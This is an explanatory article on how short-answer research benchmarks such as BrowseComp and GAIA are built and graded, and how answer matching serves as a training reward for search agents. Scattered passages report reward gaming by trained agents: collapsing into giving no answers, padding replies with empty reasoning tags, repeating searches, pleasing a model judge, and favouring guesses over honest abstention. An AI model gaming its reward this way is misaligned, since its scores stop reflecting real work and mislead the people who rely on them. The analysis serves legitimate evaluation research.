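# Short-answer research benchmarks as training targets, and the research skills they leave unrewarded

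## How short-answer research tests are built and graded

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and decides when to stop and answer. Companies sell these agents as research assistants, and people who build or buy them usually judge them with a short-answer benchmark, a set of research questions that each have one brief reference answer. A program checks whether the agent's answer agrees with the reference. Developers also train agents on the result of that check, so anything it misses affects training as well as rankings.

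A deep research agent is a search agent meant to carry out many steps of research. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training methods, describes two possible end products: a concise answer to an objective question, or a structured report with citations for an open one. Short-answer benchmarks test the concise answer, although deep research agents often produce the report.

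One question in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial of the bacterium H. pylori in acne patients, held from January to May 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An agent might search for "H. pylori acne trial 2018" and get a handful of titles and snippets, including a journal article on another trial and the NIH entry itself. The agent opens the entry, checks its dates against the question, finds the enrollment figure and replies "90." This matches the reference answer, so the attempt scores a point.

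The full record of an attempt, called its trajectory, consists of the queries, the pages, the reasoning and the final answer. It can be long. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question in their tests. Answer matching grades only the final answer, by comparing it with a reference answer, so the rest of the trajectory doesn't affect the result. Li and colleagues write this as g(ŷ(τ), y\*), where τ is the trajectory, ŷ(τ) is its final answer, y\* is the reference answer and g is the rule used to compare them.

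### BrowseComp and the backwards question

BrowseComp is a widely used benchmark of this kind. OpenAI released it in April 2025 with 1,266 questions, all written by "trainers," people whom AI companies pay to write and rate material for models. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the trainers worked backwards from the answer. They picked a person, place or thing, chose several properties that together single it out, and asked what has them all.

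One published example asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father spent over three decades in law enforcement. The trainer who wrote the question started from the series and looked up its cast. The agent has to work from the cast details back to the series, and no index lists television series by the occupations of the actors' fathers. Suppose there were 500 short-lived series in that decade with five leading actors each. The agent could have to read up to 2,500 biographies to find the answer, but only five to check a proposed one.

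Many questions are longer than this one. The average BrowseComp question is about 129 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, according to *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Questions built this way come in two types, which *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark modeled on the original, labels. A parallel-branching question lists independent clues, and the answer must satisfy all of them, as in the television series example. A multi-hop question requires the agent to find one thing before it knows what to look for next.

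InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* lists several checks that OpenAI's trainers ran to make sure each question was difficult. They confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI's o1 and an early version of its Deep Research agent all failed the question. They also ran five Google searches to make sure the answer was not on the first page of results, and they aimed for questions that most people could not solve within ten minutes. According to *LakeQA* (2026), which reviews earlier benchmarks, trainers added further criteria if a second person found the answer in that time.

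The checks seem to have worked. Open Deep Research, a simple open-source agent, turns the question into a single search query, opens the top result and answers from that page. When Allabadi and colleagues tested it on 60 BrowseComp questions, it got none right. A version that split each question into parts and searched repeatedly got 10 percent right.

People also struggled with these questions. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, trainers attempted 1,255 of them and reached an answer within two hours on 29.2 percent. Of those answers, 86.4 percent matched the reference, so trainers matched it on about a quarter of all attempts. Wang and colleagues later ran a similar trial on their own, newer questions, in which six people with a two-hour limit and no AI assistance solved 22 percent.

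Some direct evidence also supports the claim that answers are easy to check. Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI's Deep Research agent failed certain questions in all 64 attempts. When OpenAI gave it the answers, it could find supporting evidence for most of them.

Uniqueness is harder to establish. A trainer can confirm that the chosen answer fits every clue, but showing that nothing else on the web fits would take the same exhaustive search that makes the question hard. OpenAI encouraged trainers to stick to subjects they knew and to layer their criteria, and it removed 21 of the original 1,287 questions because the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous. When Chen and colleagues looked for documents to support each answer, they still found faults. The writer of one question had merged an author and an actor with the same name into one person. For another question, the key gives one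 username as the author of a forum story credited to three. Chen and colleagues had to look for documents because BrowseComp's key contains answers but no sources, which also means that a grader working from it has nothing to compare an agent's evidence with.

OpenAI presented the benchmark as a test of persistence and creativity in finding information, not of research in general. The company acknowledged that it leaves out long answers and ambiguous requests, which are a large part of what real users ask for. InfoQ quotes OpenAI's comparison with programming contests, which it calls "an incomplete but useful benchmark for coding agents."

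Later researchers who wanted ambiguous requests had to create them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) took 830 BrowseComp questions and hid all but two weak clues in each, so the agent had to ask the user for the rest. A model then searched for at least one other person or thing that fit the two remaining clues, and found one for 699 of the questions. The hidden clues, up to 20 per question, had made a single reference answer possible.

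### HotpotQA, SimpleQA and GAIA

Three older benchmarks use short answers for somewhat different purposes.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a system can combine facts from two places. Crowd workers saw pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions that needed both, about 113,000 in all. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple." A paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on another album gives the band, Malfunkshun. In one version of the test, the system receives the two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. In the other, it has to find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

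The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer, so HotpotQA can grade evidence as well as answers. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) lists the original baseline system at 44.4 percent for exactly right answers, but only 11.6 percent when the full set of supporting sentences must also be exactly right. Grading evidence this way is practical when the relevant text is a few known paragraphs, but much less so on the open web, where two good researchers may read entirely different pages.

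SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with a single fact as its answer, and was originally designed to test what a model knows without looking anything up. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required each question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Two trainers had to reach the same answer independently, and at least one of four replies from OpenAI models had to be wrong.

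GAIA's 466 questions cover a broader range of tasks for a general assistant, and may require web browsing, a calculation, a spreadsheet or a photograph. One question shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. People found the tasks tedious but manageable and scored 92 percent, while GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent in 2023. By October 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed an agent at 64.8 percent on the public questions.

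### Three ways to match an answer

Agreement between a reply and a reference sounds like a simple thing to establish, but benchmarks do it in three ways that can disagree.

Exact match gives one point if the reply is identical to the reference answer and zero otherwise. Programs usually ignore capitals, punctuation and articles when comparing the two. GAIA uses a variant called quasi exact match, which cleans up the reply according to whether the reference is a number, a string or a list. It relies on a prompt that tells the agent which format to use.

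Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the reply, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The remaining option is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answer or report. For short answers, the judge receives the question, the reply and the reference, and checks whether the reply matches the reference.

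Wei and colleagues illustrate their judge's grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The table lists four of their sample replies and adds the scores that exact match and F1 would give each one.

| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | 1 | 1.00 | Correct |
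| "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" | 0 | 0.33 | Correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | 0 | 0.50 | Incorrect |
| "I don't know the answer to that question" | 0 | 0.00 | Not attempted |

The second reply is right and contains ten words, two of which are in the reference, so its precision is 0.2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.33. The third reply names a player who did not score, but it has a higher F1 because it is shorter. Exact match gives both replies the same score. Only the judge ranks the second reply above the third, which is a good reason to use one whenever agents answer in sentences.

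The reported score also depends on the grading rule, so scores graded under different rules should not be compared directly. On HotpotQA, the baseline system scored 44.4 percent on exact match and 58.3 on F1. *CAFE* (2026) reports scores of 7.7 percent and 10.6 percent under two different rules for one small search agent on a set of BrowseComp questions.

BrowseComp uses a model to grade answers. Chen and colleagues follow the same grading method and print the judge's instructions. The judge extracts the final answer from the reply, compares it with the reference, and returns yes or no, allowing a small margin for numbers. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. The agent's reply also includes an explanation and a confidence figure between 0 and 100 percent. Neither affects the mark, though the confidence figure is used in a separate statistic.

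BrowseComp's yes-or-no grading has no equivalent of SimpleQA's third grade, "not attempted," so a reply with no answer scores the same as a confident error. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 63 failures by a web-search agent on BrowseComp questions and found that in 33 of them the agent had explicitly said it could not find a match.

### What a careful researcher does, and what counts

This invented benchmark question illustrates the gap between the work and the grade: "A lighthouse on a northern island was designed by an engineer who had earlier lost a bridge to a flood. A literary magazine that lasted fewer than ten issues took its name from the lighthouse. In what year did keepers first light the lamp?" The reference answer is 1871.

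| What a careful researcher does | Does it count toward the mark? |
|---|---|
| Starts with the rarest clue, the magazine | No |
| Lists candidate lighthouses and drops those that fail a clue | No |
| Confirms every clue for the one that is left | No |
| Notices that a visitors' guide gives 1869 and the lighthouse authority's register gives 1871 | No |
| Traces the guide's date to an old encyclopedia that cites nothing | No |
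| Works out that builders finished the tower in 1869 and keepers lit the lamp two years later | No |
| Looks for another lighthouse that fits equally well | No |
| Decides that the evidence is good enough to answer | Only in that an answer appears |
| Cites the register and mentions the conflicting date | No |
| Says how sure she is | No, though some benchmarks record it separately |
| Answers "1871" | Yes |

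An agent that did all of this gets one point. An agent would get the same point if it found 1871 on the only page it opened, settled on the wrong lighthouse that was first lit in the same year, or remembered the date without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how often models can answer from memory by taking away all their tools, and the best model still answered 44.5 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries.

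A step marked "no" in the table can still affect the score. Few agents will guess 1871 by luck, so a correct answer is fair evidence that the agent either found the lighthouse or already knew about it. But the steps that deal with the conflicting dates affect the score only when the unreliable source would have led to a different answer, and the way these benchmarks are written tends to remove such cases. SimpleQA dropped questions on which its two trainers disagreed. When Wei and colleagues looked for remaining faults, they found some questions on which reputable sources contradict each other. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Such questions are a problem for an answer key, but they would be rather good for testing research skill.

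Mentioning the conflict can even lower the score. The reply "1871, although a visitors' guide says 1869" gets zero on exact match and about 0.29 on F1. BrowseComp's format avoids this penalty by putting the final answer on its own line, but the note about the guide still adds nothing to the score.

Mialon and colleagues acknowledge in GAIA's list of limitations that they do not grade the path to the answer, because different paths can be correct and they saw no simple way to score them. They also point out that real users often leave details out of their questions. A good assistant would then show where its information came from, or rely on whichever source it trusted most. Grading either behavior for accuracy is difficult, so they left that for later.

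### Why designers chose this format anyway

The most obvious reason to use short answers is that they take less work to grade. A long reply may contain dozens of factual claims, and somebody has to check each one. Wei and colleagues limited SimpleQA to single facts to avoid this, while conceding that skill with short answers may not carry over to long ones. The work in a short-answer benchmark comes at the start, when the questions are written and checked. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each GAIA question took two hours of annotator time, including validation by two more people, and about a third of the questions needed correction or removal. After that, any agent can be graded automatically. This is even more attractive for training, which requires more grading than testing does.

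Wei and colleagues also checked 300 of their judge's decisions by hand and disagreed with two. In a larger check, a third trainer answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. Fifteen of those were right, 13 were the trainer's own mistakes, and 28 exposed problems with the question or the answer key. Those 28 put the benchmark's error rate at about 3 percent, which is low but starts to matter once the best agents differ by only a few points. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later considered the labels noisy enough to justify a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

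Short-answer tests also keep writing style from affecting the score. People and models that grade open-ended writing can respond to things other than its accuracy. Mialon and colleagues cite a model judge's tendency to prefer whichever option it reads first, and compare their own format to the "proof of work" puzzles used in computing, which take a lot of effort to solve and almost none to check. An agent that writes three persuasive pages about the lighthouse and concludes with the wrong year, 1869, gets the same zero as an agent that writes only "1869".

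## How a matched answer becomes a training reward

A matched answer adds a point to an agent's score when a benchmark grades the finished agent, and developers use the same point to train agents through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and a program adjusts the model to make its better-scoring attempts more likely. A score that depends only on the final answer, and not on how the model reached it, is called an outcome reward.

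In their survey, Li and colleagues point out that this kind of training needs no examples of good research. It needs thousands of questions with reference answers, and a reliable way to compare answers. At two hours per question (the figure for GAIA), people can't write them fast enough, so developers often have a language model write them.

### Writing and filtering the questions

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. The pipeline starts from one document in a large collection of web pages and retrieves others on related subjects. A language model reads the set and writes a question, an answer and the chain of reasoning that connects them.

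The question must follow one of five templates. In a "bridge" question, the agent must identify an unnamed person or thing from one document and then look up a fact about it in another. In an "intersection" question, the agent must find the one thing that meets conditions taken from different documents. The other three involve counting, comparing, or working back from a product to its maker. The model must also disguise at least one clue, for example by replacing a name with a job title or a date with "around the mid-2010s," so that a direct search for the clue won't work.

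One of the resulting questions asks where a Filipino Olympian beat a Nepali boxer by unanimous decision. It describes the Filipino, without naming him, as the man a Thai former flyweight champion once knocked out in a rematch. The answer is the Jakarta Expo Boxing Hall.

The pipeline then filters the questions. A program checks that the reasoning cites at least two sources. A model then rejects questions that contain their own answer, that a trivial search would solve, or that need only one of the documents. A separate model call answers the question from the documents without seeing the proposed answer, and the pipeline drops the question if the two answers disagree. Among the remaining questions, it prefers those with longer reasoning chains and more documents, and it penalizes long answers.

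These filters make the questions harder and the key more reliable but, like SimpleQA's requirement that two trainers agree, they probably also remove some questions on which sources conflict. The pipeline also rejects any question with a redundant cited document. A second source that confirms the first counts as redundant, so the remaining questions tend to need each document for a different fact.

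Developers also try to remove questions that the model can answer from memory, since these don't require a search. One system in the survey by Li and colleagues discards any question that the untrained model gets right at least once in ten tries.

### The Search-R1 recipe

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out a training recipe that many later systems follow or modify.

The model receives a question and a short instruction to reason, search any number of times, and then answer. It writes each query between a pair of tags. At the closing tag, the program pauses the model, runs the search and pastes the results into the text. The model then continues until it writes an answer between another pair of tags or reaches its limit on actions. Jin and colleagues deliberately left advice on how to do research out of the instruction, because they wanted to see what the training would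 produce without it.

The reward is the exact-match score of the final answer, either 1 or 0. An update changes how likely the model is to write the same reasoning, queries and answer again. The update excludes the retrieved passages, which are part of the trajectory but which the model did not write. Jin and colleagues found that this exclusion made training more stable.

They tested the trained models on seven question sets, including HotpotQA. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 41 percent higher, in relative terms, than the same model with other retrieval methods, and a model with 3 billion parameters scored 20 percent higher. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar recipe that also gives the model no worked examples of reasoning to copy.

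### What the model learns from eight attempts

Recipes differ in how they turn rewards into updates. Most of the recent systems in the survey use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

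Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the lighthouse question, and two of them end with the correct year, 1871. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Some versions use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.

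The same calculation for other numbers of correct attempts gives these results:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

The six unsuccessful attempts may differ greatly. In one, the agent might discover that its sources disagree, fail to find the lighthouse authority's register, and reply "I could not establish this." In another, it might invent the year 1874. Both have an advantage of −0.58. Abstention (declining to answer because the evidence found is insufficient) can never score higher than a guess under this reward, and a guess is sometimes right. If seven attempts end in abstention and the eighth in a lucky guess, the guess has an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention has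 −0.38. A designer can change this by penalizing wrong answers, but the standard recipe includes no such penalty.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, even if some of the failed attempts included excellent searches.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, found that a considerable share of their training questions were too easy or too hard to produce any difference between attempts. They ran the untrained agent 256 times on each of about 12,000 questions to measure its success rate. They kept questions with a success rate between 2.5 and 10 percent from a difficult set, and between 2.5 and 50 percent from an easier set, which left 5,512. The filtering alone took around three million graded attempts,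 which is feasible only when grading costs almost nothing.

A failed attempt can also contain useful work. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the agent must count how many of three women share a surname with the head of a nonprofit. It gathered enough evidence to support the correct answer, two, but then searched an incomplete page for the name "Bush," found no match, and concluded that the answer was zero. Under GRPO with an outcome reward, the useful early searches receive the same negative advantage as the final mistake.

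### Two correct answers, one careful and one not

The reward also doesn't distinguish careful from careless research among successful attempts. Suppose that in one of the two correct attempts at the lighthouse question, the agent checks the register and explains why the visitors' guide gives a different date, while in the other it copies 1871 from the first page it opens. Both attempts receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73.

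The reward may even have a weaker effect on each step of the careful attempt. In Search-R1's version of GRPO, the update averages over all the text the agent wrote in an attempt. If the careful attempt is four times as long as another, each word in it gets a quarter of the weight. *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the advantage by the number of steps.

They used this correction because, without it, long attempts dominated the training and the agent drifted into repeating the same search call while its score fell. Wan and colleagues, however, saw no clear change in performance when they removed GRPO's length adjustment together with its division by the standard deviation. Either way, the adjustment depends only on how long an attempt is, so a check of the register and a pointless repeat of an earlier search count equally toward the length.

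As Nguyen and colleagues put it, the idea that a correct answer reflects effective tool use is "more hoped for than guaranteed."

One possible remedy is to give each step its own credit, which is the main purpose of TRACE. After every search or page view, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the reference answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. The credit for a step is log(d₁/d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the average negative log-probability of the reference answer before and after the step, each plus a small constant. This value falls as the answer becomes more likely, so a step that halves it receives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69.

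In the boxing example, the agent's first search earned +0.88, and opening a report of the match earned +5.86. The agent then searched the report to confirm the venue, which earned +0.00. Tao and colleagues intended this, because an agent that earned credit for confirmation could collect more by confirming the same fact repeatedly. They add the step credits to the ordinary outcome advantage, so a confirming step still shares in the reward for the final answer.

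Even a plain outcome reward can strengthen careful habits if they lead to more right answers. Suppose the first page is wrong for 10 out of 100 training questions, and checking a primary source corrects eight of them without causing new errors. An agent that checks will receive 0.08 more reward per question on average. This difference is small, but over thousands of attempts it should make checking more common. Rewording a failed query, reading a whole page rather than a snippet, and testing a candidate against every clue can all become more common in the same way. For example, Wan and colleagues found that the agent opened web pages more often after they selected questions by difficulty.

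The benefit of checking depends on how often the first page is wrong. If the filters have removed most questions with conflicting sources, the 10 in 100 might be closer to 1 in 100, and checking would rarely affect the reward. Citing the register, mentioning the guide's date and stating a confidence level don't change the answer, so the outcome reward doesn't train the model to do them.

### Choosing which examples to copy

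Supervised fine-tuning also uses answer matching to select the finished examples that the model learns to imitate.

In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, research about 6,000 difficult questions many times each. The model used a fixed collection of 15 million documents and did not see the reference answers. After removing faulty trajectories, the team had more than 97,000. They then discarded those with wrong final answers and trained a smaller model on the remaining 55,000 or so.

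With only about eight hours of training on eight processors, the smaller model improved from 20.8 to 54.8 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses BrowseComp questions with a fixed set of documents. Its score on GAIA rose from 50.5 to 64.1 percent, although none of its training used the live web.

Imitation has one advantage over an outcome reward. The smaller model copies the whole trajectory, so if the larger one checks its sources, the smaller one can pick up the habit even where checking made no difference to the answer. But the filter doesn't favor trajectories that check sources. It keeps one that copied the right year from the first page and removes a careful one that ended with the wrong year.

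Abstention disappears even earlier, because the first round of filtering removed trajectories that failed to reach a conclusive answer within the time allowed. The smaller model therefore had few if any examples of an agent that searched thoroughly and then reported that the evidence was insufficient.

Many developers combine the two methods, using imitation first and then reinforcement learning. About half of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues are trained this way. An untrained agent may fail every attempt at a hard question, in which case GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Imitating a few good examples first helps the agent get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then build on those.

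### Exact match, F1 or a model's judgment

The three ways to match an answer also behave differently as rewards. Many systems use word-overlap F1 because its partial credit seems useful for an agent that is still learning. But F1 can also give credit to wrong answers, as in the World Cup example.

Wan and colleagues collected more examples of F1's errors. When the correct birthday was June 16, 1911, the reply "June 16, 1909" scored 0.67. When the answer key was "56000," the correct reply "56,000" scored zero. Errors like the first can make wrong answers more likely during training. Suppose that two of eight attempts give the correct date, one gives the wrong year and scores 0.67, and the other five score zero. The mean reward is 0.33, so the attempt with the wrong year has an advantage of +0.76, and GRPO would reinforce it.

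Researchers replaced F1 as the training reward with a cheap model judge given the reference answer, and the agent learned much better. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because the final test also used a model judge from the same family. Still, the cheap judge seems to have been accurate. It agreed with the stronger judge used for testing on 97.62 percent of 1,176 answers. The team checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found that the cheap judge was wrong in 15 and the stronger one in 13. An even cheaper model worked about as well for training.

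Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared F1 with exact match, using the Search-R1 set-up and a model with 7 billion parameters. They also tested a modified version of F1. These are the average scores, in percent, on seven sets of questions:

| Reward used in training | Exact-match score | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 |
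| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 |

The agent trained on exact match did better than the one trained on F1, even when both were measured by F1, because training on F1 tended to collapse. The agent's overall score would drop sharply, mostly because it had stopped giving answers.

In the earlier calculation, guessing was better than abstaining, but that holds only if some guesses succeed. A missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, so an agent that is usually wrong loses little by giving no answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent starts doing this because it is simpler than working the answer out.

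The agent had not learned to abstain usefully. If it had been declining questions when its evidence was weak, the answers it still gave should have become more accurate. Their accuracy stayed roughly the same, which suggests that it was skipping easy and hard questions alike.

Xu and colleagues fixed the reward by subtracting 0.1 if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. This stopped the collapse and produced the best averages in the table. But the second penalty also makes giving no answer worse than giving a wrong one. In the earlier lighthouse example, if two attempts were correct, five were wrong and earned zero, and one searched but gave no answer, GRPO would assign an advantage of −0.54 to each wrong attempt and −0.76 to the one with no answer. An agent could avoid the penalty by writing "I could not establish this" as its answer, but that would earn zero, the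 same as an invented answer.

Neither study compared all three rewards. Wan and colleagues argue that exact match is too strict, but they compared their judge only with F1. Plain F1 did worse in both studies, so for a new system the evidence favors a judge that has the reference answer and takes little compute, or exact match if the answers have a predictable form.

The update method also matters, though it doesn't change which answers count as correct. Xu and colleagues compared three methods and found that GRPO was the least stable and REINFORCE, which is older and simpler, was the most stable. Wan and colleagues also got better results when they replaced GRPO with a method related to REINFORCE.

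### The case for a checkable reward

An outcome reward leaves out a great deal, but there are good reasons to use one.

A reward based on matching a short answer is hard to game because writing style doesn't affect the score. This matters even more in training, where an agent makes a huge number of attempts and whatever raises the reward becomes more common. A model judge with a reference answer is less rigid than exact match, but it only has to decide whether two short answers agree, which leaves little room for persuasion.

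Jin and colleagues decided against training a separate model to assign rewards, partly because of the cost and partly because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training. Li and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey, concluding that verifiable final rewards "remain the anchor" of this kind of training and describing model judges as expensive or easily gamed. They also warn that detailed rewards for individual steps can lead agents to exploit those rewards or avoid using tools. Elsewhere in the survey, however, they call outcome rewards alone weak for reasoning over many steps.

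A checkable reward doesn't prevent every kind of bad behavior. Nguyen and colleagues observed the repeated searches, and Xu and colleagues saw agents trained on exact match fill their replies with empty reasoning tags. Performance fell in both cases, so the developers could see that something had gone wrong. When an agent learns to please a judge, its score goes up, and the problem is much easier to miss.

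The other main argument is that persistence in search is a real skill, and outcome rewards build it. An agent can't compare the visitors' guide with the register if it never finds the register. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find a database company's earlier name. After several failed searches, it reworded its query and found a result stating that Errplane had become InfluxData. An agent that gives up after the third search gets no outcome reward.

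Rewarding matched answers can produce large gains. Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model using GRPO and a reward based almost entirely on exact match, without step credits or demonstrations. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 7.2 to 30.0 percent, and a larger model's score rose from 8.4 to 36.4 percent. Adding step credits raised the scores further, to 35.6 and 42.6 percent, but most of the improvement came from the outcome reward.

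The agents also improved in settings where they had not trained. They trained only on a fixed collection of documents, yet the smaller model's score on GAIA, with the live web, rose from 24.2 to 38.8 percent. Its score on xbench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search benchmark, rose from 19 to 44 percent. On the original BrowseComp, it gained much less, from 3.3 to 5.1 percent, while the larger model rose from 4.4 to 10.8 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance, but an increase from 7 to 30 percent is unlikely to be.

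## How to read a short-answer score when choosing a model

Short-answer scores also help people choose between models. During training, a developer may save dozens of copies of a model, called checkpoints, and release the one that scores best. The developer then quotes that score in its announcement, and buyers compare it with rival models' scores.

A short-answer score may measure a different task from the one the product is built for. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* introduces an agent optimized to write well-researched reports, but part of the evidence it gives for the agent's quality is a score on BrowseComp, which grades short answers rather than reports.

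### Browsing scores in late 2026

BrowseComp was very hard when it came out in April 2025. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a list of published results, gives scores of 0.6 percent for GPT-4o without browsing and 51.5 percent for Deep Research, an agent OpenAI had trained for this kind of task. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 91.5 percent for the new model.

The table compares it with other recent scores. The settings come from OpenAI, Steel.dev and LLM Reference, another site that collects benchmark results.

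| Model | BrowseComp score (%) | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | Best result at any effort level |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2 | With context management; 90.4 without it |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | One agent at maximum effort, with a budget of 10 million tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | One agent, best result at any effort level |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | Best result at any effort level |
| Ornith-1.5-397B | 86.6 | Not recorded |

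The top four scores are within 1.1 percentage points of each other, or about 14 questions out of 1,266. They also come from models running at or near their most expensive settings. A customer who chooses a lower effort level to save time or money may get noticeably worse results.

### How much of a score comes from the set-up

A BrowseComp score measures a whole system, which includes the model, its search tool, the program that runs it (often called a harness) and the limits on how long it can work. Published scores for GPT-5.4 show how much the parts besides the model matter. The scores below come from Steel.dev's list, except for one from a post by The Rundown AI (2026) about the launch of Google's Deep Research Max.

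| How GPT-5.4 was run | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Parallel's harness, with Exa's search | 40.0 |
| Parallel's harness, with Tavily's search | 42.0 |
| Parallel's harness, with its own "Advanced" search | 51.0 |
| Parallel's harness, with its own "Basic" search | 53.0 |
| Comparison figure in the post about Google's launch | 58.9 |
| OpenAI's own test, at extra-high effort | 82.7 |

Parallel sells search services, so it was comparing its own products with its competitors'. Its harness allowed up to 25 searches and page visits per question, which may explain part of the gap between its figure and OpenAI's.

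The choice of comparison figure can also make a new product look much further ahead. Google's agent scored 85.9 percent, which puts it 27 points ahead of GPT-5.4 using the figure in the post, but only about 3 points ahead using OpenAI's figure. The same post listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 45.1 percent, while Anthropic reported 83.7 percent.

Some of the largest differences in scores come from context management. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search fills that space with old results, so the developer has to decide what the agent keeps. One method, "discard-all," deletes the search history when it gets too long and restarts the agent from the question. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6 percent with this method and 69.0 percent with a simpler one that condenses the history. GLM-4.7 scored 52.0 percent in its standard set-up and 67.5 percent with context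 management. Kimi K3, which could hold a million tokens without context management, gained only 0.8 points from it.

The method that works best on BrowseComp may not be the one a researcher would want. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that summarizes its history in three groups: facts it has checked against a source, claims that other sources contradict, and claims that need more work. This is a sensible way to keep notes for a report. But for BrowseComp they followed earlier work and used the discard-all method instead, so a buyer can learn little from the agent's score of 64.6 percent about how well those notes work.

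Running several agents together can also raise a score. On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 percent as a single agent and 88.5 percent in a multi-agent configuration. Scores on other benchmarks depend on the harness too. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on the game-based test ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when OpenAI's adapter preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls.

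### Changing one part at a time

Comparisons of models' short-answer scores often change several things at once. BrowseComp-Plus makes it possible to change only one, because every agent searches the same collection of about 100,000 documents. The collection includes human-verified documents that support each answer and many related documents that do not.

Chen and colleagues ran the same agents with different retrievers, the programs that decide which documents to return for a query. BM25, an older method, looks for matching words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a language model that compares texts by meaning. GPT-5 scored 55.9 percent with BM25. With the Qwen retriever, it scored 70.1 percent and needed slightly fewer searches.

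The effect on GPT-4.1 was larger. It scored 14.6 percent with BM25 and 35.4 percent with the Qwen retriever. Each search result showed only the first 512 tokens of a document, and when GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose to 43.6 percent. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly. Most of its wrong answers therefore came from not finding the evidence, and a better search tool fixed some of them without any change to the model.

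Changing the retriever can even change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 19.0 to 14.6 percent with BM25, but lost by 28.7 to 35.4 percent with the Qwen retriever. A company that plans to connect a model to its own document search can't assume that the model that scores best on the public web will also score best there.

Scores also depend on the model's effort setting. With the Qwen retriever, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 24.9 percent at low effort and 42.9 percent at high effort, while its average number of searches rose from about 2 to 18.

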